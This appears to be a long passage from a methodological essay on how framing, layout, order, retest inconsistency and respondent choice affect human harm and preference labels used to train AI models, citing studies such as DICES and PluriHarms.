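Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, proposes that framing effects occur because people hold several stable intuitions that contradict each other, rather than because they have no settled opinion. Someone can feel that the certain option is right when the outcomes are described as lives saved, that gambling is right when they are described as deaths, and that the right answer must be the same in both cases. If he is correct, a respondent could label each wording the same way month after month, but the labels for the two wordings would still conflict, and better measurement would not show a developer which one to train on.

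An experiment in *Fallible but improvable* (2026) suggests that people can resolve part of the conflict themselves. In it, 1,313 participants judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. The two answers differed in 62% of pairs, by about 1.7 points on average. Participants then judged the cases again, either one at a time, as before, or with each pair together on one screen. They reduced 56% of their inconsistencies when they saw the cases separately and 68% when they saw them together. Across all groups, they removed 46% of the inconsistencies entirely and left 30% unchanged. Asking participants whether their earlier answers were consistent had no clear further benefit.

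A second look is therefore worth including when the aim is a considered label, but it would spoil a study of framing, because respondents who notice that two vignettes are equivalent will tend to make their answers match. To measure how each person's answers shift, researchers should keep the two versions well apart. They could instead give each version to different people, but would then learn only the net shift.

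Hiring experts is unlikely to help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that high academic expertise did not appear to reduce framing or order effects in the types of scenario they tested. Their earlier results, which Demaree-Cotton tabulates, also included judgments about principles. Among philosophers who first read cases of side effects, 62% endorsed the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Only 46% endorsed it among those who first read cases of killing as a means. A company that shows experts a few cases before asking them to approve a written rule could influence whether they approve it by choosing which case comes first.

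### What layout did to hate-speech labels

Most of this evidence comes from moral dilemmas, but labelling work has similar problems. In an early study by Beck and colleagues (2022), annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They labelled 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

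Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, studied how such differences affect a trained model. They randomly assigned 917 annotators in the United States to five layouts of the same task, which was to label tweets from a set of 3,000. Everyone read the same definitions, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
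| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| One screen each, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| One screen each, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The highest rate of hate speech labels was a quarter above the lowest, even though the tweets and definition were the same. The single screen had the lowest rates for both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or they may have distinguished the two categories more sharply because they saw them together. The results are consistent with either explanation.

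The researchers then trained separate copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, on the labels from each layout. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it. On test labels from all five layouts combined, the scores ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others.

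Layout clearly changed the labels, but its effect on the models was modest. For hate speech, the models' predictions agreed with one another much better than the majority labels from the different layouts did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.75 and 0.84 for the predictions and between 0.48 and 0.60 for the labels. Training evidently averaged out some of the inconsistency. Some of the disagreement between labels would also have appeared with the same layout, because each majority came from just three people. A shift in the overall rate is harder for training to average out, because it pushes many labels the same way.

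### Harm ratings and preference pairs since then

A task given before the rating can change how harmful people find the material. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 participants completed a step that drew on their lived experience before they rated, and 44 did not. The average harm rating was 3.12 with the step and 2.78 without it. The rise was at least as large among people without relevant lived experience (2.68 to 3.08) as among those with it (2.88 to 3.16). Ratings of the same item also varied more after the step. The higher ratings may be better informed, or participants may have taken the step as a sign that the researchers expected harm. In either case, a cut-off chosen for one version of the task would be wrong for the other.

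What respondents have just read can also affect their judgments. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that, after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the next one a lower subjectivity score than they otherwise might have. This was one person's impression, though the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech. By analogy, a series of vignettes that opens with three replies giving dangerous instructions could make a fourth, milder reply look harmless.

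*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a direct test on material for training assistants. Fifteen participants rated how harmful it would be to answer certain prompts, including two pairs with the same meaning but different wording. The design is right, but the sample is far too small. With 15 people, a standard test would reliably detect an average change only if it were at least about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. That is larger than the average effect in McDonald and colleagues' studies of this kind.

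Preference pairs cancel out wording that makes both replies look equally worse, but one reply still has to come first. If respondents favour whichever reply they read first, the usual formula for a reward model needs an extra term *p*:

P(A chosen when shown first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + p)).

When A comes second, *p* lowers its log-odds of being chosen. Suppose 70% of respondents choose A when it comes first and 56% when it comes second. In log-odds, these are 0.85 and 0.24. Their average, 0.54, is the real difference between the replies, so respondents would choose A about 63% of the time without the position effect. Half the gap between them, 0.30, is *p*, the effect of position. If the two replies were equally good, this effect would lead respondents to choose the first one 58% of the time.

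*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to a model trained to predict human choices between assistant replies. The model had learned to prefer the first reply, and on average the order of the replies affected its scores 1.5 times as much as their content did. This bias was the model's own and doesn't show that the people had favoured the first reply. Engineers must therefore vary the order again when they train on the pairs, even if the researchers varied it when they collected them. According to the paper, random order balances the bias over many examples but doesn't remove it from any single score.

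People can change their minds about which of two actions is worse depending on whether they rate the actions separately or compare them. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants. People rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few when they judged the actions separately, but reversed that order when they judged them side by side. Separate ratings may mainly reflect a reaction to the direct killing, while a comparison makes the number of lives saved easier to weigh. If judgments of assistant replies reverse in the same way, a classifier trained on single ratings and a reward model trained on pairs could rank the same two replies in opposite orders, even with the same respondents.

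### Why a larger sample does not help

Random error shrinks as the number of ratings grows, but an error that all respondents share does not. If the wording adds *b* points to everyone's rating, individual ratings have a standard deviation of *s* and *n* people rate a vignette, the typical error of the average is

√(b² + s²/n).

The error never falls below *b*, however large *n* becomes. Suppose *s* is 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the developer calls a reply harmful if its average rating exceeds 50. One vignette would average 47 under the wording the developer meant to use, but the actual wording adds 5.5 points (a *d* of 0.22), which raises the expected average to 52.5. The vignette is then wrongly labeled harmful about 71% of the time with 30 ratings and 99% of the time with 540, because the average of a larger sample tends to fall closer to 52.5.

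Varying the wording or order helps because the error is then no longer the same for everyone. The simplest way to vary the order is to shuffle the deck separately for each respondent and record the position of each vignette. In the 144-vignette design, with 540 respondents and decks of eight, the opening vignettes alone provide 540 ratings that no earlier case can have influenced. That is about 135 for each type of reply, enough to estimate the difference between two types with a standard error of about 3 points. If the estimate from the full data is very different, earlier cases are probably affecting later ones.

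When two descriptions of the same facts seem equally fair, half the respondents should see each, a method called *counterbalancing*. The average of their answers may not match anyone's considered view, but it no longer depends on which description a writer happened to choose. Kern and colleagues similarly recommend using several layouts, since none of their five was clearly best. Using an LLM judge instead would not avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the scoring criteria significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests.

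The word used to ask for a judgment may affect the answer, so it should be tested separately. Kern and colleagues cite a classic survey example in which asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements gets different answers from asking whether it should "allow" them. Moral psychologists have used many terms as if they were interchangeable. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, compared "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" on 15 vignettes. *It's not right but it's permitted* describes the research on such differences as mixed.

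"Harmful" and "acceptable" differ in meaning more than most of those words do. A respondent may think that explaining how to pick a lock does some harm but is still acceptable. A developer who wants to measure both should ask each question of a separate, randomly assigned group, because people who have just called a reply harmful may feel obliged to call it unacceptable. If each group has 270 respondents and strictness varies between people with a standard deviation of 12 points, the average difference between the two questions would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. Part of that difference will come from the words' different meanings. To isolate the effect of wording, the developer would also need to compare phrasings that mean the same thing, such as "harmful" and "not harmless".

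The comparison is much less precise for a single vignette, because each group would supply only 15 ratings of it. The difference would have a standard error of about 9 points, so many labels would flip by chance. The developer should publish the average shift and the exact questions, and collect more ratings under both wordings for vignettes near the cut-off. If a label still depends on the wording, it is better to record the case as disputed than to train a classifier on the answer the chosen adjective produced.

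## Testing whether the same person gives the same answer twice

People sometimes change their answers even when the wording and order stay the same. Suppose a respondent reads the vignette about the former partner's phone and gives the reply a harm rating of 55, just above the developer's cut-off of 50. The respondent may have a settled view, or may usually rate the case around 45 and have felt stern that day. We can't tell which from one rating. If the respondent sees the vignette again two weeks later and gives another rating near 55, a settled view is more likely.

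If 60% of respondents call a reply harmful, perhaps 60% of people firmly believe that it is and the rest firmly disagree. Or perhaps everyone is undecided and would call it harmful six times out of ten. Asking more people does not separate these possibilities, but showing the same people the vignette again can, because in the first case they would give the same answer and in the second many would not.

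### Repeated choices between kidney patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. In Study Two, the larger of two studies, the patients differed in up to five details, such as the years of life they would gain and their time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two, so someone who finished Study Two had judged each of them 20 times. The researchers recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, but analysed only those who gave at least half of the 600 answers, which left 19 and 52.

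They defined stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient that person chose more often.

| Repeated pairs | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Three with an obvious answer | 99.0–99.5% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Three meant to divide people | 89.7–95.3% | 85.8–87.9% |

In Study One, only one of the three pairs meant to divide people really did, and it had the lowest stability.

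The stability measure cannot fall below 50%, so a score of 86% is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who tossed a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often. On the controversial pairs in Study Two, individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any repeated pair.

Participants' answers were least stable on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each detail, used the weights to score both patients, and treated a small gap between the scores as a sign of a difficult choice. They did not ask participants how difficult the choices felt. On the controversial pairs, answers were more stable when the gap was larger (a rank correlation of 0.54). This correlation is partly circular because answers to the repeated pairs helped determine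 the weights, so switching between the two patients would have brought their scores closer together.

Rushing does not seem to explain why participants switched answers. On the controversial pairs, they spent an average of 11 to 14 seconds on answers that differed from their usual choice, and 9 to 10 seconds on the others. In Study Two, participants also had to confirm every choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so misclicks probably explain little of the switching.

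A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. It avoided the circularity by estimating the weights from pairs that appeared only once. On average, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and again did so more often when the choice was difficult. Some relied on fewer details as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. A developer might reasonably want to follow a change in how someone weighs the details, but has no reason to follow random variation.

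Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of reasoned change in their study of six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. They had 288 people rate each dilemma twice on a seven-point scale, 6 to 8 days apart. About half the ratings changed, by an average of nearly two points. Of all ratings, 14% crossed the midpoint and about 11% moved onto or off it, so people kept the same verdict (should, should not or neither) about 75% of the time.

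Most of the movement looks like wavering. If people had changed their minds for good reasons, most of the changes should have lasted. But in a third round with 241 of the participants, the odds of crossing the midpoint on a dilemma were about five times as high for those who had crossed it before as for those who hadn't. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them.

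### The limit on a model's accuracy

Suppose people give their usual answer to a contested case 86% of the time. Their answers on two occasions match if both are usual or both are unusual:

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76.

A model that knew everyone's usual answer would score 86% when tested against single answers, because it could not predict when people would depart from their usual answer. The match rate is 76% if everyone is equally stable. If stability varies between people as much as it did in Study Two, with a standard deviation of about 14 points, the match rate rises to about 80%, but the limit on the model's accuracy stays at 86%.

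The limit also makes models look more alike than they are. A model that gets a person's usual answer wrong in a fifth of cases would score about 72%, 14 points below a perfect model instead of 20. Testing against the majority of three answers from the same person would raise the limit to about 95%. Keswani and colleagues found that models' error rates were 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were unstable than for stable people.

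When answers are yes or no, random changes also shrink the measured effects of attributes. In the earlier phone example, 10% of respondents called the instructions harmful in the innocent case and 70% in the former-partner case. If each respondent gave the opposite of their usual answer 15% of the time, the study would record 22% and 64%. The effect would shrink from 60 points to 42, and the share calling the instructions harmful in the innocent case would more than double. Respondents probably change their answers less often in clear cases, as they did in the kidney studies, so the distortion would be smaller. Random error in numerical ratings does not shrink the effect in this way, provided it averages out to zero.

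*Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) found that such errors are common in conjoint experiments, where respondents choose between two profiles with randomly varied details. The researchers repeated eight published political science studies and ran other surveys, with 9,472 respondents in total. When the same choice reappeared moments later, people picked the same profile only about 75% of the time, which implies that they gave their usual answer about 85% of the time. The researchers also developed a correction for the resulting bias, which requires a survey to repeat just one task, according to R-universe's guide to their software, *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*.

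### Retests of text labels and chatbot replies

Labelling offensive language is a little closer to judging chatbot harm than the kidney studies and the dilemmas are. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. People gave the same label 74% of the time, both overall and for offensive language. The texts were unusually hard because the researchers had chosen ones on which earlier annotators disagreed. But every annotator's self-agreement fell between 67% and 82%, so the inconsistency wasn't limited to a few careless people. The researchers found such checks reported in only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics.

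*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small retest in which people compared two replies to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One reply drew on stored information about them. Ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. They repeated their choice for 74% of the pairs where they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", though with so few pairs that difference could be due to chance. The researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs, where it predicted 73% of the choices. If people match themselves 74% of the time, the highest possible score is about 85%, so the model was closer to the limit than it appears.

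| Judgment | Time between answers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two profiles to choose (Clayton and colleagues) | moments | 75% |
| Which of two assistant replies is better (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 3 days | 68% |
| Whether to sacrifice one person for five (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | 6–8 days | 75% |
| Whether a text is offensive (Abercrombie and colleagues) | 2 weeks | 74% |

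These figures are similar partly by coincidence, because the studies used different scales and some deliberately chose difficult cases. Still, a developer who plans to use single answers to contested cases should expect roughly a quarter of them to change if the same people are asked again.

No published study seems to have had a large group rate the same assistant replies for harm on two occasions. The closest evidence is in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, which analyses two existing datasets. In the first, people scored the quality of chatbot replies, and some scored the same exchange more than once. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The second, *PluriHarms* (2026), contains harm ratings from 0 to 100 by 100 people, each of whom judged all 150 prompts. Since no prompt appeared twice, the paper compares ratings of prompts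 with the same meaning. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Some of those gaps reflect the change of wording, so these figures don't show how often a rating would change on a second reading of the same prompt.

### Separating disagreement from inconsistency

A simple model divides the variation in ratings by its source:

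rating = overall average + vignette + person + person-by-vignette + residual.

The vignette term is how much more or less harmful people find a case than the average case, and its variance, V, represents the differences a developer wants to measure. The person term, with variance P, is how strictly someone rates cases in general. The person-by-vignette term, with variance PV, covers lasting disagreements about particular cases. For example, someone who was once tracked through their phone may always rate the phone vignettes higher than other people do. The residual, with variance E, is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

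If every respondent rates every vignette, strictness cancels out of the comparison. The reliability of a vignette's mean rating over *n* respondents is then

V / (V + (PV + E)/n).

This is the share of the variance in the averages that comes from real differences between vignettes. Suppose V is 200, PV is 250 and E is 150. If different people rate different vignettes, as in the 144-vignette design, differences in their strictness no longer cancel out, so P must be added to PV and E. The last column below sets P at 144, a standard deviation of 12 points.

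| Respondents per vignette | Everyone rates every vignette | Different people rate each vignette |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Real ratings can be less reliable than this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI replies about mental health. Their ratings of the likelihood of harm had a reliability of 0.16 for a single expert and 0.37 for the average of all three. By the same formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 21 experts. These figures reflect both lasting disagreement between the experts and passing error, which call for different responses.

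One rating per person per vignette is not enough to separate PV from E. In the example, we could estimate their sum, 400, but not whether they are 250 and 150 or 50 and 350. Even a dataset as complete as *PluriHarms* has this problem, because nobody rated the same prompt twice.

A second rating of the same case by the same person lets us separate E from PV. The person's strictness and lasting view of the case are the same both times, so subtracting one rating from the other cancels them and leaves the difference between two residuals, which has a variance of 2E. Half the average squared difference therefore estimates E, and subtracting E from 400 gives PV. If E is 150, a person's two ratings would differ by about 14 points on average. The correlation of 0.66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found similarly means that about two thirds of the variation between people's ratings of a given dilemma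 lasted a week.

The relative sizes of PV and E determine what more data can achieve. Asking one person five times and averaging the answers reduces E but not PV, so reliability rises only from 0.33 to 0.42. Asking five people once each raises it to 0.71. For a label meant to represent a group, new respondents are always a better use of money than repeats, though a few repeats are enough to estimate E. If E is large, the developer should look for unclear vignettes or questions. If PV is large, clearer wording may not help, and someone has to decide whose view the label should follow.

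Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a similar way to classify individual texts. If people disagree with one another but each gives the same answer twice, the text is probably subjective. If they also change their own answers, it is probably ambiguous. Their experiment did not support this. Researchers sorted the texts by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and these categories were not clearly related to either kind of agreement. The experiment had 16 annotators and only two rounds, so estimates for a single text were bound to be rough.

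### Planning the repeats

In the 144-vignette design, each of the 540 respondents could judge a ninth case that repeats one of their first eight. The resulting 540 pairs of ratings would be enough to estimate the overall match rate with a standard error of about 2 points and E to within about 6%, but there would be fewer than four pairs per vignette, too few to identify the unstable ones. If the developer repeated only 12 vignettes, each would get 45 pairs, and its match rate would have a standard error of about 6 points. Most of the 12 should be close to the cut-off, where a small change in the rating flips the label. If E is 150, a person whose settled rating is 55 would give a rating below 50 about a third of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for a person whose settled rating is 80.

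Repeating vignettes within a session misses changes that take days and may overstate consistency if respondents remember their answers. The developer should therefore also invite about 100 respondents back to judge their whole deck again. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) tested a questionnaire after one week and after two. The longer gap was chosen to reduce recall further while still capturing stable differences between people. A two-week gap also suits vignettes. One return visit is usually practical, since 356 of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 461 original participants came back after a week. More people drop out when the schedule is long. Only 29 of the 82 recruits in Boerstler and colleagues' Study Two answered every question.

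Researchers can disguise a repeated vignette by changing details that shouldn't matter. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their details, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names but kept their gender and ethnicity. In the phone vignette, the user could leave the phone on a bus instead of a train. Larger changes disguise the repeat better but may affect the judgment, and researchers would then mistake a framing effect for inconsistency. Placing many other cases between the two versions avoids that risk.

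Attention checks catch people who aren't reading. Boerstler and colleagues, for example, included patients who would supposedly lose years of life from a transplant, and discarded any session in which a participant chose one. Such checks don't catch attentive people who have no settled view, and Clayton and colleagues found low self-agreement even among highly attentive respondents. Repeating questions isn't enough either, because someone who calls every reply harmful without reading it will be perfectly consistent. A study needs both, along with a few obviously harmless and obviously harmful cases.

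Excluding respondents just because they are inconsistent is risky. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will still contradict themselves on about a quarter of repeats, so one mismatch is weak evidence of carelessness. Exclusion can also change the labels considerably. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that removing the most inconsistent people from the *PluriHarms* data flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of respondents gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. They may have been more careful, but people who rate almost everything near 100 also rarely contradict themselves, so the filter may have selected for strictness rather than care. A developer who uses such a filter should check how the labels change without it.

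## Choosing respondents and handling their disagreement

Careful respondents who stand by their answers still disagree about what is harmful, so a label depends partly on whom the developer asks. The developer could show the phone vignette to members of the public, regular users of assistants, people who have been stalked by a former partner, or police officers who investigate stalking. The majority view might differ between these groups even if everyone answered carefully.

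### Whose judgment a label represents

Developers have reason to ask the public because assistants affect people who never chose to use them, and no narrower group has an obvious right to set the limits for everyone. A representative sample also lets a developer estimate what share of people find a reply harmful. Students are easier to recruit, but a student sample did poorly when researchers compared vignette answers with real decisions. Most members of the public, however, know little about drug interactions or how stalkers operate, and they can miss a danger that the text does not spell out.

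Domain experts are more likely to notice harm. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compared expert labels with the majority view of about 100 US respondents for 350 chatbot conversations. The labels differed for 34% of the conversations. Only the expert label was "unsafe" in 30% of all conversations, and only the majority label was in 4%. Expertise may not explain the whole gap. The experts defined the rating guidelines, under which a reply could count as unsafe for promoting a brand or a political position, so they may have been quicker to spot breaches of policy as well as harm. Experts also have no special authority over trade-offs. A pharmacologist can estimate how dangerous a combination of medicines is, but that knowledge doesn't determine how much risk an adult should be free to take.

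People exposed to a harm may recognise it when others miss it. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a DICES conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. Of the 23 Black respondents, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White respondents. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and chance alone could produce a few gaps of that size among 350 conversations. Still, the history of lynching makes a real difference plausible.

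Ratings also depend on whose harm annotators are asked to judge. Annotators for *Just a strange pic* (2025) rated AI-generated images separately for harm to themselves and harm to others. They gave lower scores for harm to themselves, but the gap was smaller among non-White annotators than White annotators. With a single question about "harm", each annotator would have had to decide whose harm to count.

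Exposed people may overlook how a refusal affects everyone else. Someone who has been stalked might want the assistant to refuse every request to locate a phone, including requests from people who have lost their own. Likely users experience the effects of such refusals directly, which is the main reason to ask them. They are less reliable judges of harm to third parties, as the preference for full compliance with malicious requests in Zheng and colleagues' study suggests.

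A developer can ask each group about the part it knows best. Experts could estimate how likely an injury is, people exposed to the risk could say how bad it would be, users could say what they would lose from a refusal, and the public could judge whether the risk is worth taking. The developer could instead use trained raters. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes crowd raters, who report their own views, from trained raters, who apply detailed guidelines. Trained raters may agree with one another more often, but their labels represent the views of whoever wrote the guidelines.

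### How 100 people rated the same 150 prompts

*PluriHarms* aimed to find the cases that divide people. It started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and used DeepSeek-V3, a language model, to write eleven versions of each, from completely benign (level 0.0) to unambiguously harmful (1.0). In an example about locks from the model's instructions, the lowest-level prompt is about how a pin tumbler lock works, the middle one is about how to open a lock with everyday items, and the highest is about how to pick a house lock quickly without leaving a trace.

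This produced 62,612 prompts. Two other models tagged each prompt with the harmful actions and effects it might lead to and the human values it touched on. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines candidate sets and keeps the best ones, then selected 150 prompts on varied topics, mostly with levels in the middle of the range. The target was 64% between 0.4 and 0.6 and only 2% at the two extremes.

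These levels are less precise than those of a factorial design. DeepSeek could raise the level by making a prompt more specific, by alluding to something forbidden or by making the request seem more immoral. When ratings rise from one level to the next, nobody can tell which change caused the increase.

The 100 respondents all lived in the United States and rated each prompt as if an assistant had answered it helpfully and accurately. The researchers excluded eight other people who failed attention checks. The respondents understood the scale, since they gave an average of 92 out of 100 to three plainly harmful test prompts and 7 to three plainly harmless ones.

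The intended level and the human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59, which is too weak for the intended level to replace human ratings. Including so many mid-level prompts lowered the correlation. If the relationship is roughly linear, a set with equal numbers of prompts at every level would have given a correlation of nearly 0.8.

Respondents disagreed most about prompts with intended levels from 0.4 to 0.8. One of these was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, because when ratings average 7 out of 100, most of them have to be close together.

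### Why respondents' traits explained so little

The researchers used separate statistical models to find out what predicted the ratings.

| Predictors | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Traits of the respondent | 2.3% |
| Traits and their combinations with one another | 6.9% |

Respondents gave higher ratings to prompts about immediate dangers, such as harm to children, self-harm and crime. Ratings were also higher among respondents who had more experience of online abuse or used social media more, and lower among those who were male, politically liberal or more educated.

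A share of 2% means that the measured traits barely predict who disagrees with whom, not that people largely agree. Suppose 50 people rate a prompt 10 and 50 rate it 90, and both groups have the same mix of ages, education and politics. Those traits would explain none of the variance, even though the two groups are 80 points apart.

In these models, a trait such as age, alone or combined with other traits, could also only predict how strictly a person rates in general, because it is the same for every prompt. Someone who is strict about drugs and lenient about jokes may have the same average as someone with the opposite views. When the researchers let traits combine with features of the prompt, they did find differences in what people were strict about, though each effect was small. For instance, the weight people gave to harm to children varied with their race, sexual orientation and politics.

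Even when the researchers described the prompts with features from a language model's internal activations, they could explain only 39% of the variation. Some of the rest is lasting disagreement about particular prompts, but the researchers can't tell how much because the data has no repeated ratings.

The shares of variance attributed to traits may even be too high. With 100 respondents, 13 traits unrelated to harm judgments would still appear to explain about 13% of the differences in strictness by chance. If strictness made up 15% of all the variance, those traits would appear to explain 2% of the total, roughly what the study found. The trait models also accounted for differences between prompts but not for the relatedness of each person's 150 ratings, which makes individual traits look more statistically significant than they are.

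Respondents' own earlier ratings predicted their other ratings much better than their traits did. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict the same person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points out of 100. With the group's average ratings instead, the error was 25.4 points, hardly better than the 26.3 points with no examples. Given individual ratings, GPT-5 did about as well as GPT-4.1. A written summary of a person's values, which GPT-4.1 had inferred from the ratings, was less useful than the ratings themselves, with an error of 23.3 points.

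Predicting individuals' ratings cut the error by 23%, so some of the disagreement is predictable and not pure noise. But a model could achieve part of that reduction just by learning that someone rates everything high. Comparing the model with the group average plus a fixed adjustment for each person would show how much of the gain comes from different views about particular harms.

### What demographic groups can and can't predict

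Earlier research on chatbot conversations gave demographic groups a larger role. Aroyo and colleagues studied the 350 DICES conversations, in which people had tried to provoke LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. They aimed to recruit ten US respondents for each combination of three generations and four racial or ethnic categories, and everyone rated every conversation. After the researchers removed 19 people for poor-quality work, 104 remained, nearly half of them from Generation Z.

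Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with others from the United States and India, totaling 252 respondents and 1,340 conversations. They used a Bayesian multilevel model, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect. Race alone made no clear difference for most groups, but it did in combination with other factors. South Asian women were more likely than White respondents to report a safety problem, and East Asian women were less likely. The estimated chance that an Indigenous respondent would answer "unsafe" rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while for White respondents it rose by 11 percentage points.

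Some of these estimates rest on very few people; only ten respondents, for example, were Indigenous. Indigenous respondents with a high-school education or less were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White respondents to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, so the direction of the difference is uncertain. Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. Older respondents gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the text, but fewer "unsafe" ones according to a figure caption. Adding combinations of traits to the model barely changed its predictive power.

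*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4 with the DICES respondents. GPT-4's yes/no ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average human rating, compared with 0.51 for the median respondent. Averaging removes much of the error and idiosyncrasy in individual ratings, so a model can match the average better than most people do without representing any group well. When asked which of two racial groups had found a conversation less safe, GPT-4 did no better than chance.

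GPT-4's ratings also differed from the human majority's on particular kinds of content. Of 27 conversations that GPT-4 rated safe and most respondents rated unsafe, 17 contained innocuous advice on subjects such as medicine, law and relationships. People who needed the advice might also have rated these conversations safe.

Later studies also found group differences, but most suggest that group membership predicts individual answers poorly. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on five sets of ratings, including DICES. Adding a respondent's age, gender, race and education helped the model predict that person's other ratings, but adding an identification number helped much more. For people outside the training data, demographic details improved predictions by almost nothing. The model had mainly used rare combinations of traits to recognise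 individuals.

Other recent results are similar. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared several tasks and found the weakest demographic signal in the DICES safety ratings. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found small but detectable associations between demographics and labels of harmful election content. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged each short scenario, and demographic groups were about equally likely to choose actions that showed a given trait. Equal averages can still hide disagreement about particular scenarios. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that much of the variation in labels may come from individuals disagreeing about certain items.

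Groups can differ greatly even when demographics explain little of the variance. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), Black annotators' odds of labelling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of White annotators. Yet differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, while demographics and unexplained error together accounted for the other 8%.

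Inferring one person's view from the average of their group is called the *ecological fallacy*. The inference often fails, even for the lynching conversation, which was chosen for its racial contrast. Guessing that every Black respondent called the conversation unsafe and that no White respondent did would be right for 32 of the 48 people (67%), compared with 52% for guessing "unsafe" for everyone. Developers have good reason to recruit a diverse sample, because otherwise they may never hear some views. But they can't replace a missing respondent with a demographic profile, or assume that one member of a group speaks for the rest.

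### Averaging over disagreement

Two replies can have the same average rating for very different reasons.

| Ratings from ten people | Mean | Rate it above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ratings of 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Five ratings of 10 and five of 90 | 50 | 5 |

A developer who keeps only the mean rating can't tell the two replies apart. Every respondent finds the first reply borderline, and a more cautious version might satisfy them all. Half the respondents see almost nothing wrong with the second reply and the other half find it seriously harmful, so a compromise might satisfy neither side.

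Supporters of averaging can point out that single answers are unreliable, that people misread instructions and that an assistant must act whether or not people agree. Those who want to preserve disagreement reply that much of it is not error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, describes disagreement in many subjective tasks as irreducible, but also notes that some annotators choose labels to maximise their pay.

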